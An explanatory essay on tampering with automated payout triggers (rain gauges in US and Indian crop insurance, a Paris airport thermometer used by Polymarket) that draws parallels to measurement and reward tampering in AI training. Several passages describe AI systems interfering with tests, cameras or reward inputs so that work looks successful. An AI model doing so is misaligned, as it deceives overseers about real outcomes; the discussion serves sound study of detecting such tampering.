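# Tampering with automated payout triggers, and what it shows about measurement tampering in AI training

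## Payout triggers and measurement tampering

A payout trigger is a rule that releases money when a stated measurement meets a stated condition, without separate proof of loss or entitlement. The most familiar example is parametric insurance, which pays according to a measured index, such as rainfall or wind speed, instead of the policyholder's assessed loss. NAIC's *Parametric Disaster Insurance* (2023), a guide from the US insurance regulators' association, gives the example of a policy that pays $100,000 if an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or greater occurs. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and many blockchain contracts also pay this way.

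People who stand to gain from a measurement sometimes corrupt it, and AI models can do something similar during training. Training pushes a model to increase a score or some other feedback, called the training signal. A model can sometimes score well without doing the task by making the measurements behind the score show a good outcome that has not occurred. AI researchers call this measurement tampering.

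### Why contracts pay on a measurement

Under an ordinary indemnity policy, the policyholder files a claim after a loss, an adjuster assesses the damage, and the insurer pays based on that assessment. A parametric policy involves no adjuster, and its main advantage is speed. According to Wharton's *Parametric Insurance for Disasters* (2020), payment often arrives within days, while an indemnity claim can take months. NAIC gives slightly more cautious figures of weeks for parametric policies and months or years for indemnity claims.

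*Corruption risks and mitigation approaches in climate risk insurance*, published by the anti-corruption research centre U4, points out that settling claims without an adjuster also costs less and leaves the insurer and policyholder less to dispute. The savings matter most for very small policies in poorer countries, which could otherwise be unprofitable to sell because of the cost of handling claims.

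A parametric payment does not depend on the size of the loss, so a farmer with drought cover still has every reason to save the crop. NAIC also suggests that the risk of fraud falls for larger contracts, because the event is large and a third party verifies it. This is persuasive for an earthquake measured by a national seismic network, but much less so for a payment that depends on one rain gauge in a field. The definition presented to US insurance legislators in *Parametric Insurance* (Rabinowitz, 2026) requires an "independently reported event parameter", and protection against fraud depends heavily on that independence.

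### From a rain gauge to a payment

The Indian insurer ICICI Lombard sold a policy of this kind to farmers in the state of Andhra Pradesh. *Statistical Analysis of Rainfall Insurance Payouts in Southern India* (Giné, Townsend and Vickery, 2007) describes its terms for the 2006 monsoon. The contract divided the season into sowing, flowering and harvest phases. The sowing phase lasted 35 days and began once total rainfall since 1 June had passed 50 mm, or on 1 July if it had not passed 50 mm by then.

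The reference weather station recorded the rainfall each day, and the insurer added up the readings after two adjustments. Any day with more than 60 mm counted as 60 mm, because heavy rain runs off the fields, and any day with less than 2 mm counted as zero, because light rain evaporates before it soaks in. The adjusted total, called the index, determined the payout. At the Mahabubnagar station, the contract paid as follows for the sowing phase.

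| Index for the phase | Payment per policy |
|---|---|
| Above 70 mm (the "strike") | Nothing |
| From 70 mm down to 10 mm | Rs. 10 for each millimetre short of 70 |
| Below 10 mm (the "exit") | Rs. 1,000 |

Suppose the gauge collects 95 mm over the phase: 85 mm in one storm, 5 mm on another day, and 1 mm on each of five more. The storm counts as 60 mm and the five days of drizzle count as nothing. The index is therefore 65 mm and the policy pays Rs. 50, although more than 70 mm fell. At an index of exactly 10 mm, the payment is Rs. 600. Below 10 mm, it jumps to Rs. 1,000, which represents complete crop failure.

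When Giné and colleagues applied the 2006 terms for 14 stations to decades of past rainfall, they found that the policies would have paid in about 11 percent of phases, and the full Rs. 1,000 in about 1 percent. The average premium was roughly Rs. 100. No one visits the farm. The payout depends on the rainfall the station recorded, so a farmer whose field stayed dry while the station got a storm receives nothing.

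A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules. Unlike an insurer's clerk, it can't look up a weather station's figures, because it has no access to facts outside the blockchain. It needs an oracle, which is a data source or process that supplies such facts. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a contract between two developers that moves cryptocurrency from one to the other according to the temperature in a certain city on a certain date. An oracle can have many parts, each of which requires trust in somebody. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) separates the choice of data source, the access of those who feed data in, the combining of their reports, the handling of disputes, and the final use of the result on the blockchain.

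Parametric insurance contracts name a third party, usually a government agency, to verify the trigger, which is the job an oracle does for a smart contract. But mistakes are harder to correct in a smart contract. Duley and colleagues imagine one that pays out every day for a year based on the temperature on a single date. If people learned the next morning that someone had tampered with the thermometer, nobody could correct the figure or stop the payments.

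### What counts as tampering

The term "measurement tampering" comes from work on AI. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses it for cases in which an AI system interferes with several measurements at once, so that its work looks successful even though it hasn't produced the result its overseers wanted. In one example, a model is rewarded when the code it writes passes a set of tests. The model can write working code, or it can interfere with the tests so that they pass anyway.

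In Roger and colleagues' simplest example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, with two cameras to score its work. If both cameras show the diamond and it is there, they call the result a real positive. If the system has replaced both video feeds and the diamond is gone, the result is a fake positive, with the same score but the opposite ground truth (the actual state of affairs). If the system alters only one feed, the pictures disagree, which gives the overseer a clue. The second camera then works as an independent check, meaning a measurement that the same tampering would not also corrupt. The researchers built four datasets to test whether software can tell real positives from fake ones, with mixed results.

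They also require the measurements to be robust enough that they could not all go wrong together by chance, so that a fake positive needs some "intention" (the quotation marks are theirs). Payout triggers often fail this condition. A drought policy may rest on one gauge, and an accidental blockage can produce the same reading as tampering. To apply to contracts, "measurement tampering" therefore has to cover cases with a single measurement. "Good" results also have to include a dry gauge, because that is the reading that pays a drought policyholder.

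Basis risk, the chance that an honestly measured index and the actual loss disagree, can also look like tampering from the outside. Malawi had bought drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments, before the drought of 2015–16. As NAIC recounts, many farmers had switched to a crop with a shorter growing season, which the drought hit harder than the pool's model assumed. The model estimated modest losses, so the policy paid nothing at first, although no one had tampered with a measurement. An investigation then led to a recalibration and a payment. Basis risk can also lead a policy to pay people who lost little. A payout without a loss is therefore weak evidence of fraud under a parametric policy, though it would be close to proof under an indemnity policy.

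Tampering with a payout trigger also differs from lying on a claim form. A claimant who lies misstates a loss to an insurer that intends to assess it, and the adjuster's job is to catch the lie. A pure payout trigger requires no statement of loss. However, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2026) notes that policyholders with parametric cover may still need to provide proof of loss, and some jurisdictions in India and South Africa require it. Where proof is required, a dishonest claimant would have to both tamper with the measurement and lie about the loss.

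The last related concept is the broader category of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Measurement tampering is one kind of reward hacking, but much reward hacking leaves the measurement intact. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent often optimises the objective exactly as its designers wrote it, and the objective itself is flawed. For example, a website might reward its recommendation system for the time users spend there, as a proxy for their satisfaction. If the system learns to keep people scrolling unhappily, the site still measures their time correctly. Measuring it more accurately would not help, so the designers would have to reward something else.

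### Where a measurement can go wrong

Someone can corrupt a payout measurement at any of three points: the quantity itself where it is measured, the instrument, or the record or report.

Corrupting the quantity means changing the conditions in front of the sensor. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes that pay landowners for storing carbon in soil. Moisture affects the optical readings from which models estimate the carbon, and seven of the paper's eight calibrated models gave higher estimates for drier soil. A landowner who dries the site before the measurement can collect money for carbon that is not there. The oracle then passes on what the paper calls "a true reading of an engineered reality", because the sensor works as it should and the report is accurate.

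Corrupting the instrument means making it respond wrongly to conditions that nobody has changed. Tampering with the thermometer in the city-temperature contract is one example, and ranchers in Colorado interfered with rain gauges to collect drought insurance. A party can also falsify the record or report after the instrument has taken its reading. Duley and colleagues give the example of a party who bribes the oracle to report a temperature below 10°C when the thermometer correctly showed a higher one.

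Where the tampering happens determines which precautions work. A seal on the instrument doesn't prevent a false report, and a tamper-proof record of every reading doesn't help if the instrument is wrong. Neither helps if the landowner has dried the soil. In that case, even a second sensor on the same spot may fail as an independent check, because it measures the same altered soil.

### Reward tampering

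AI researchers had laid out the problem in a similar way before the term "measurement tampering" appeared. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) considers an agent that learns to maximise a numerical reward. A reward function, typically a computer program, computes this number from information about the world.

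They distinguish two ways for the agent to interfere. In reward function tampering, it influences the function by rewriting the program, overwriting its output, or meddling with the human feedback that trains it. In RF-input tampering ("RF" is short for reward function), it influences the information the function receives. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.

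In the formal version, the reward is R(S; Θᴿ), where S is the state of the world and Θᴿ determines which reward function is in use. The observation is O(S; Θᴼ), where Θᴼ determines how the observation relates to the task-relevant features of the world. Reward function tampering changes Θᴿ improperly, and RF-input tampering pushes Θᴼ outside its intended range. Some variation in Θᴼ is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and its camera sees something else.

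In the rainfall policy, the payout schedule corresponds to the reward function, and the gauge readings are its input. Tampering with the quantity, the instrument or the record corrupts the readings but leaves the schedule unchanged, so all three are roughly RF-input tampering. Reward function tampering would correspond to altering the terms of the contract.

The match is inexact in several places. "The record" can fall on either side, because a false daily reading changes the input to the payout schedule, while a false entry for the final amount due changes its output, which Everitt and colleagues count as reward function tampering. The GPS example belongs with the instrument, although the car only found an existing bug. Corrupting the quantity is the most awkward case, because when an agent puts a picture in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and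 colleagues address this by asking how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task, instead of to the whole state of the world. By that test, both the picture and the dried soil count as tampering.

The line between tampering and other reward hacking is also unclear. Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward tampering from "gaming" a badly specified reward function, but then describe tampering with the reward function's input (RF-input tampering) as a kind of gaming. Roger and colleagues trace the ambiguity to how the designers word the reward. An AI system that doctors a vault's cameras has gamed the specification if the reward on paper is for the appearance of a diamond in the vault, but has tampered with the reward if it is for a diamond in the vault. Contracts have the same ambiguity. "Pays if the gauge records less than 10 mm" and "pays if less than 10 mm of rain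 falls" are different promises, even though the same gauge is used to settle both.

They note that an agent that acts on the same observations that determine its reward has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to choose its actions. It loses this reason when the reward function uses separate observations. This applies directly to insurance, where a farmer can judge the season by looking at the field and needs the official gauge only for the payment.

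Cases of fraud against payout triggers can suggest hypotheses about tampering with AI training signals. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminology to reward hacking, uses theories of human offending in this way without treating machines as offenders. With both payout triggers and training signals, somebody chose a measurement in advance, attached a reward to it, and relied on it instead of looking directly at the outcome. The people in the fraud cases knew what the measurement was for and usually had reason to fear the law. Whether a model in training has anything like a motive is a separate and harder question. Each case raises the questions of what made the measurement easy to corrupt and how anyone noticed. The harder step is to work out whether the same weakness, or the same check, would exist if a model in training took the policyholder's place.

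## Rain gauges and weather stations in crop insurance

Ranchers in the United States can buy federal insurance that pays when too little rain falls. The policy, called Pasture, Rangeland and Forage (PRF), covers land used for grazing and hay, and pays according to a figure called the Rainfall Index. In 2016 and 2017, a small group covered and damaged rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas to lower the index, and the insurance paid them about $3 million. Farmers in India have similar insurance, which pays based on readings from automatic weather stations. Officials in the state of Maharashtra suspect people of tampering with stations to trigger payments. In Rajasthan, farmers found that the figures used to refuse a claim did not match the stations' readings.

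### How the Rainfall Index works

The Risk Management Agency, which oversees federal crop insurance for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), runs the programme. At the time of the fraud, it took its rainfall data from the Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Center's grid divides the country into cells of 0.25 degrees latitude by 0.25 degrees longitude. In southern Colorado, a cell measures about 17 miles north to south and 14 miles east to west.

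The Center gave each cell one rainfall figure a day. According to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage*, the figure came from at least four stations, the reporting stations closest to the middle of the cell that day. Some stations miss days, so the set could change from day to day. The Center then interpolated, estimating the cell's rainfall from the measurements around it. The nearest station had the most influence on the estimate and the furthest had the least, according to the agency's training slides for the programme, *Rainfall Index (RI) Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Technology* (2017). Many cells contain no station, and where one does, the cell's figure will not equal that station's reading.

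The insurance year has eleven overlapping two-month intervals, from January–February to November–December. The index for each interval is the cell's rainfall as a percentage of that cell's average for the same months since 1948. An index of 60 means 40 percent less rain than average. Only rain that falls during an interval counts toward its index, so heavy rain in March does not affect the index for April–May.

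The buyer chooses a coverage level, such as 90 percent, which sets the trigger. If the index ends below the trigger, the policy pays, and the payment grows as the index falls:

Payment per acre = protection per acre × (trigger − index) ÷ trigger

The protection per acre is the most that the policy could pay for an acre. It is the product of three numbers: a base value for an acre in that county, the coverage level, and a "protection factor" that scales the insured value up or down. An example in *Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage (PRF) Rainfall Index*, from the crop insurer NAU Country, has a base value of $9.60, a coverage level of 90 percent, a protection factor of 120 percent and an index of 60. The protection per acre is $9.60 × 0.90 × 1.20, or about $10.37. The index is 30 points below the trigger of 90, a third of the way to zero, so the policy pays a third of $10.37, or about $3.46 an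 acre. The same policy would pay as follows at other levels of rain.

| Index for the interval | Payment per acre |
|---|---|
| 90 or above | Nothing |
| 75 | $1.73 |
| 60 | $3.46 |
| 30 | $6.91 |
| 0 | $10.37 |

Each point below the trigger adds about 11.5 cents an acre. Unlike the Andhra Pradesh policy, this one has no jump in the payout at a lower threshold. A policyholder must divide the insured value among at least two intervals that do not overlap. If a rancher insured 1,000 acres on these terms and put half the value on this interval, an index of 60 would pay about $1,728.

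A typical premium is about $200 for each $2,000 of possible payout, according to the Colorado Sun. The government pays roughly half, and the rancher's half is due only at the end of the season, when a payout may cover it. Nathan DeLay, an agricultural economist at Colorado State University, told the newspaper that the land covered by the insurance grew from 98 million acres in 2018 to 291 million in 2023.

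Nobody inspects the pasture before the policy pays, and the USDA Risk Management Agency warns buyers about basis risk, the risk that payouts won't match actual losses. This risk can be large even when every gauge works. Benami, Ramanujan and Cecil (*Rain check*, 2025) simulated the insurance programme in Texas from 2012 to 2023 using rainfall estimates with five times finer resolution. The decision on whether to pay would have differed in 13 percent of cases, and payouts would have been 46 to 83 percent of the amounts under the original data. The simulation involved no tampering, so these differences came from the choice of dataset alone.

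### The Colorado and Kansas gauges

Many official gauges in the region are tipping buckets. Rain runs through a funnel into one of two small buckets on a seesaw. When the bucket fills, it tips and closes an electrical circuit, which registers a hundredth of an inch of rain. According to The Colorado Sun, weather staff saw repeated storms cross southeastern Colorado in the winter of 2016 and the spring of 2017 while the buckets did not tip.

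During the same months, field technicians began to report kinds of repairs that their managers had never seen. On New Year's Day 2017, a US Geological Survey crew on a routine visit to Syracuse, Kansas, found that someone had cut the gauge's signal wires. In February, a crew found cut wires in Coolidge, 15 miles to the west. In March, technicians found that someone had blocked, covered or punctured gauges in three towns. By the end of April, the weather office had more than a dozen repair tickets, from Elkhart, Kansas, to Ordway, Colorado.

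The damage was visible, and some of it could hardly have been an accident, but staff at the National Weather Service office in Pueblo, which oversaw the area, were slow to see it as deliberate. Jennifer Stark, who ran the office, first suspected a fault in that type of gauge. She told the newspaper that it did not occur to her or her staff "to think that humans were doing this". She has not seen another case in her 31 years with the service. Meteorologists often deal with frayed wires and clogged funnels, and they normally have no reason to ask who would profit from a dry reading. Stark's staff also did not handle insurance claims, so they lacked the information that would have explained the pattern.

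The USDA held those files, and agents of its inspector general had noticed warning signs in the insurance data. They contacted the weather service in early 2017, and someone from the crop insurance programme came to the Pueblo office. Stark recalls a thorough discussion of "what we were seeing and what they were seeing". The broken gauges could explain the odd claims the investigators had found, and the insurance payouts gave the weather staff a possible motive for the damage. The USDA then took the matter to the Justice Department.

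*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, reports that Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, both of Springfield, Colorado, conspired with others between July 2016 and June 2017 to tamper with rain gauges so that the records would show less rain than had fallen. Some of the gauges belonged to NOAA. According to the newspaper, they had insured the spring months and had collected about $3 million by the end of June 2017.

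It was much harder to establish who had tampered with the rain readings than that tampering had occurred. Unlike an ordinary false claim, a false reading doesn't have anyone's name on it, and the resulting index triggers payouts to everyone with a policy in the cell. The investigators therefore had to take care not to accuse ranchers who had simply received a cheque and may have believed there was a drought.

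Much of the evidence came from people inside the scheme. Agents approached Jagers's son in 2021, and he agreed to record a conversation with another suspect, then gave the recording device away when they met. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and later received three years of probation. Mark Fox, a former farmhand of Esch's, had covered gauges himself before storms. He extracted money from Esch for years in return for silence. In December 2020 he became the whistleblower in a civil case under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of what the government recovers. Prosecutors also charged Fox for his part in the conspiracy, but he died in 2023 before the case ended. His estate received about $500,000.

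Fox also said that the tampering had gone on since at least 2010, and he once said that Esch had dated it to 2001. He is a poor witness, since he stood to gain from a larger fraud and had already offered to lie for bail money. But his account of 2016 and 2017 matched what Esch and Jagers admitted in their pleas, and the prosecutors told the newspaper that they had looked into other years until they reached the statute of limitations. The earlier tampering remains an allegation, but if it happened, the gauges gave false readings for at least six years before anyone noticed.

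Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty. The court sentenced Esch to two months in prison and Jagers to six, and ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle the civil claims, without admitting liability beyond what their guilty pleas covered. These two penalties total $6.6 million, about twice what the conspirators had collected. People sometimes mistake that total for the size of the fraud, and the newspaper itself at one point calls it "bogus insurance payouts".

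### Why several stations did not prevent it

Each Rainfall Index estimate uses readings from at least four stations, so a single false reading changes only part of it. This appears to make the index much harder to corrupt than a policy based on one gauge, but the false reading still affects the average, and under a sliding scale even a small fall in the index below the trigger costs the insurer money. More importantly, the conspirators tampered with more than one gauge, and the repair tickets came from towns across two states.

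Using several weather stations protects an index well against faults that affect one station at a time. It is much less effective against a group of people who have a whole season to drive between stations and tamper with them, because a second rain gauge a few miles away is no longer an independent check if the same people can reach both.

The layout of the network probably widened the damage. The newspaper reports that every cell contains at least four stations, but the USDA Risk Management Agency told trainees that the stations used for a cell would likely lie outside it. Neighbouring cells therefore share some gauges, and a false reading at a shared gauge can affect payments to people miles away who know nothing about the tampering.

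The Climate Prediction Center checked its data. It removed duplicate reports and keying errors, compared each station with its neighbours and with the long-term record for the place, and used weather radar to find stations that had wrongly reported no rain. Radar should have been the best of these checks, because it detects a storm even if someone has tampered with the gauge. According to the agency's slides, however, the radar check was for removing false zeros mostly from one group of stations, the Cooperative Observer Program. Neither the Justice Department nor the newspaper explains how many of the false readings these checks caught. Some evidently got through, because the policies paid out. This was probably because the checks were designed to find mistakes. Comparing a station with its neighbours works well for that, since mistakes seldom push all the gauges in an area in the same direction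 during the same storms, but it is a weak test for coordinated tampering.

The Risk Management Agency, which was responsible for the insurance, received only the index, not the rainfall amounts, and the Center did not tell it which stations had supplied the data. The agency therefore could not trace a suspicious index back to a suspicious station, at least not from the data it routinely received. The Center did not publish the list of stations either, but the conspirators still found plenty of gauges, which stand in the open at places like airstrips and behind town halls.

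Last, under the contract the data were "conclusively presumed to be accurate", in the USDA Risk Management Agency's words, and the agency did not alter them. Such a clause is useful because it stops either side from reopening every payment with a reading from a private gauge. But technicians had found the first cut wires on New Year's Day, and insurance investigators were in touch with the Pueblo office early in the year. The dates suggest that at least some of the money went out after people in both agencies had grounds for suspicion. The programme had time to check the data. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *2026 Crop Year Rainfall Index May–June Index Interval Final Grid Indices* (2026), for example, came out on 1 September, two months after the interval had ended. But a delay only helps if someone has the authority to stop the payment, and a presumption of accuracy tends to deny them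 that authority.

The fraud therefore came to light mostly through evidence from outside the design of the index. People saw rain clouds over gauges that recorded nothing, technicians inspected the hardware, and someone at the USDA visited the weather office. An audit of the payments might have found nothing wrong. The Risk Management Agency told the newspaper that its review of improper payments for 2022 had found no errors related to fraud. If such a review takes the index as given, as the policy does, it can confirm that the insurer calculated the payment correctly and still miss that the rainfall figure is false.

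Stark's colleagues have not found any tampered gauges recently. They discussed fencing the gauge in Springfield, but the service could not realistically secure hundreds of gauges across the western states, some of which are on volunteers' land.

### Churu: the farmers' own copies

India's Weather-Based Crop Insurance Scheme covers rainfall, heat, frost, humidity and other conditions. A minister told the Parliament of India that insurers settle claims using data from automatic weather stations and rain gauges designated by the authorities. Readings from one station often determine the payment for a whole area. After a severe frost in the winter of 2011–12, readings from three stations in a single sub-district of Churu, in the desert state of Rajasthan, led to payments of Rs 6,000, Rs 3,840 and Rs 2,213 a hectare, according to a statement in Parliament by the local MP, Ram Singh Kaswan (*Need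 to provide adequate compensation to farmers under crop insurance scheme*). Frost can vary a good deal over short distances, so the gap is not evidence of tampering, but it shows how much a farmer's payment depended on which station was nearby.

Crop yields in Churu district were low in 2012, and farmers blamed the weather, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. The dispute began when the insurer, ICICI Lombard, which also sold the rainfall policy in Andhra Pradesh, refused to pay because its weather data showed normal temperature and humidity. The data came from National Collateral Management Services Ltd (NCMSL), a private company that ran the weather stations.

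NCMSL's stations stored the last 24 hours of readings, and farmers had been copying them down each day. Their copies did not match the insurer's figures. The state government asked the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, a national research institute in Pune, for its view, and the institute replied that its own data for the period agreed with the farmers'. ICICI Lombard then paid Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees).

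The institute's answer matters a great deal because the farmers had as strong an interest in a cold reading as the insurer had in a normal one. The farmers' notebooks alone would have left one party's word against the other's. Neither side had hired the institute, so adding its data makes a fairly strong case that the insurer's figures were wrong.

Nirmal Prajapat, who led the farmers' union in Churu, called the data "fudged", but nobody investigated how the figures had come to be wrong or who was responsible. Someone may have altered them deliberately, or errors may have crept in between the station and the insurer. False figures would have saved the insurer money, but that does not show that the insurer falsified them. Sources also differ on where the figures came from. In the Parliament of India's *Need to settle crop insurance claims of farmers*, Kaswan complained that the weather department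 had prepared figures far from reality, whereas Down To Earth traces them to NCMSL.

In Colorado the fault was at the instrument, whereas in Churu the instruments seem to have worked and the figures went wrong somewhere between the reading and the claim. A copy of the reading, made before the dispute began and held by someone else, exposed the error. Churu is also unusual because the disputed figures made the weather look normal, which hurt the policyholders. Both sides of a parametric contract have a financial stake in the measurement, so an arrangement that guards only against cheating by claimants is incomplete.

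Kaswan argued that the stations' reports should have become public after 15 days, but they had not. According to Prajapat, checking the readings became harder after the settlement because the insurer replaced NCMSL with another private company, Skymet, whose stations displayed the current reading but did not store earlier ones. Farmers could no longer build their own record day by day. Officials of the national insurance programme said the authorities monitored the stations regularly, but Down To Earth found no mechanism to verify the data the stations sent.

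### Jalgaon and Shrigonda: readings that did not fit

The Maharashtra cases, which Deccan Herald summarises from a report in The Indian Express, look more like the American one. In 2019, officials learned of three incidents in Jalgaon district in which people had artificially cooled instruments at weather stations to lower the temperature readings. In 2020, a station in Shrigonda, in Ahmednagar district, recorded medium to heavy rain from 28 August to 2 September. Agriculture officials concluded that someone had tampered with the rain gauge to reach the excess-rain threshold at which the scheme pays growers of fruit and other horticultural crops. The police opened a case against the people officials suspected.

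In Shrigonda, the evidence came from the weather station's own readings. An automatic weather station typically measures temperature, humidity, wind and air pressure as well as rain, and in real weather these change together. Several days of heavy rain, for example, generally come with damp air and cooler days. The Shrigonda gauge recorded rain, but according to the officials, the station's other readings did not match the conditions needed for it. Interfering with a rain gauge does not change the readings from the humidity sensor beside it, so the two sets of readings become inconsistent.

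Comparing a gauge with the other sensors on its mast is close to Roger and colleagues' example of a vault with two cameras, where a thief doctors only one picture. The check takes little work because the other sensors are already there and somebody only has to compare the readings. Its value depends on how closely those readings are linked in nature. Humidity and rainfall are only loosely linked. Damp air without rain is common, so a gauge that falsely shows no rain, as in Colorado, conflicts with the other readings much less than one that shows a downpour in dry air.

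A mismatch also does not show what caused it. A faulty gauge can record rain that never fell, and the accusation in Shrigonda rests on the officials' judgement that the gauge there had not simply failed. Honest sources can disagree too. IndiaSpend's *A 54 mm disagreement in rain data foxes Maharashtra* reports that in 2015 the state government put monsoon rainfall at 678.5 mm, or 60 percent of normal, while the national meteorological department put it at 732.5 mm, or 73 percent. More than half of the gap between the percentages came from their different figures for a normal year (1,131 mm and 1,007.3 mm). A disagreement is a reason to inspect the station, and in Colorado visits to the gauges settled the matter.

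### Cameras and a larger network

After Shrigonda, Maharashtra's agriculture department planned to install nearly 2,092 cameras at automatic weather stations. A company had offered an AI system to help watch them, and officials also wanted a campaign to explain crop insurance to farmers. Cameras could deter people from tampering with sensors in person and help identify those who do, which took American investigators years. They would not have helped in Churu, where nobody has suggested that anyone touched a sensor.

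The larger change is a national programme, the Weather Information Network and Data System (WINDS), which the Indian government launched in July 2023, mainly to support crop insurance. It aims to put an automatic rain gauge in every village council area and a full weather station in every block, the next administrative level up. Coverage has been much thinner. Lokmat Times' *Soon, automatic weather stations in 870 gram panchayats of the district* (2025) reports that one Maharashtra district had 84 stations, each covering about 25 to 40 villages. The state has since decided to put a station in every village, according to The Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Install Automated Weather Stations In Every Village* (2025).

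A denser network should reduce basis risk, because a farmer's payment will depend on a gauge closer to the field. It should also provide more nearby gauges to compare each reading against. *Weather Data Collection and Sharing Framework for Agriculture* (Arora and Khurana, 2026) sets out the plan, which calls for 239,750 new rain gauges and 4,637 new weather stations. The check that worked in Shrigonda needs a station with several sensors, but about 98 percent of the new installations will measure only rain. For these, a check would have to compare the gauge with those in nearby villages and with the block's weather station, and rain from a single storm can differ between villages even without tampering.

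Under the scheme, a private company installs and maintains the stations in each state, and a separate "quality assurance partner" is supposed to certify the instruments and assess the data. Arora and Khurana, who work at the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, found that the partner role was still unfilled in both states they examined closely, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala. Installation was also far behind. By March 2026 the WINDS portal was receiving data from 14,097 stations nationwide. In Uttar Pradesh, which needs more than 55,000 new gauges, Skymet had installed 13 by December 2025.

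The way the installing companies are paid makes the lack of an inspector more of a concern. Each company owns its equipment and rents the data to the government for an average of Rs 2,500 a month for a rain gauge and Rs 3,000 for a weather station. The government pays only for data that reach the portal, and payment is also supposed to depend on quality. Because nobody has been appointed to judge quality, a company has less reason to make sure the data are right than to keep sending them. In Kerala, the installing company belongs to a group that also helps to calculate weather-based insurance for farmers. Arora and Khurana report no misconduct by any of these firms.

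WINDS is more open than the system the farmers of Churu had. Its portal shows the public current readings and those from previous days, so nobody has to copy them down at a station. This public record makes it harder to change a figure after it has appeared, but it doesn't help with a figure that was already false when it reached the portal. The rules on who may see and use the data are also unsettled. In February 2026 the government told Arora and Khurana that its policy on sharing the data was still "under formulation". Arora's *India's framework on weather data collection & sharing needs focus* reports that experts at a webinar the Centre held in May 2026 were still asking for better data quality and a larger role for the national meteorological department.

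### The new source of US rainfall data

On 30 April 2026, the USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) announced that its Rainfall Index would switch from Climate Prediction Center data to data from the National Centers for Environmental Information (NCEI), also part of NOAA. PRF made the change on 31 August 2026, effective from the 2027 crop year. A related policy for annual forage crops will keep the old data until the 2028 crop year, according to the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index*.

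The agency said the change responded to complaints from ranchers and insurance agents, and gave three reasons for it. People can open the new data in an ordinary spreadsheet, while the old files needed special software. The agency can now work with NCEI and state climatologists to add more stations over time. NCEI has also signed a formal agreement to provide staff to answer the agency's questions and to release data on a fixed schedule. The agency expects faster payments and says that losses relative to premiums would have been nearly identical under the new data in past years.

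These reasons do not include tampering, and the USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index Crop Insurance Policy Changes* (2026), the September bulletin that wrote the new source into the policy, does not mention it either. The bulletin also added a different kind of safeguard, which requires ranchers who insure grazing land to have a stake in enough livestock to make up at least a quarter of the average stocking rate for their insured acres. This ties the policy more closely to people who need the grass, although they still do not have to show that they lost any.

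The change may still affect how easily someone could notice a false reading. The grid stays the same, but each cell's figure is now the plain average of 36 smaller cells inside it, each 1/24 of a degree across, according to NCEI's *USDA Gridded Data* (2026). The minimum of four stations was part of the old method. NCEI posts a preliminary file for each month on the fourth business day of the next month and a final one a month later. Anyone can therefore see the rainfall data used for the index, compare a cell with its neighbors, and raise a question before the final figure appears.

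In Churu, though, the farmers had readings from individual stations. The NCEI files give one value per cell, blended from station readings, so a rancher who finds a suspiciously dry cell can't tell from them which gauge to inspect.

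## A Paris airport thermometer and other sources that settle bets

The crop insurance programmes in the United States and India have some say over the weather data they use, but a prediction market can settle a bet from any published figure, with or without the publisher's agreement. In April 2026, a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded two sudden jumps in temperature, and people who had bet on warmer days won money on Polymarket, a prediction market based in New York. The French weather service, Météo-France, suspects tampering and went to the police. Two other disputes involved no instrument. One was over a map of the war in Ukraine, and the other was over a news report by an Israeli journalist.

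### From a published figure to a payout

A prediction market lets people trade shares in each possible answer to a question, such as "18°C" or "22°C" for the day's highest temperature in Paris. A share pays $1 if its answer is right and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents means that traders give the answer roughly a 5 percent chance. Traders can also bet against an answer and win if any other answer is right. Polymarket (2026) says that its users trade with one another and that the company holds no position in any market, so the winners' money comes from the losers.

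The rules of each contract name the source that decides the answer. For Paris, this was the Météo-France station at Charles de Gaulle, reportedly a single sensor near the edge of the airport. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Polymarket often takes its data directly from official websites and has no internal way to check whether the source is right. Some oracles let traders dispute a result. But if a contract pays on the figure that a station published, traders can only dispute what the station published, not whether the reading was accurate.

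Settling the bets on the day's highest temperature also mattered, because a single high reading can decide the answer and no later reading can lower the maximum. One bad reading has much less effect on a two-month rainfall total. A contract could instead settle on the highest hourly average, much as some blockchain contracts use time-averaged prices, so that a jump lasting a few minutes would count for less. Traders would be betting on a slightly different question, but they probably wouldn't mind.

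### Two warm evenings in April

At about 7 p.m. on 6 April, the temperature reading at the airport suddenly rose by about 4°C to 22°C and then fell back. It had averaged 18°C all afternoon, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

The second jump came on 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall, as it normally would towards evening. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. On both days, the evening jump produced the day's highest temperature.

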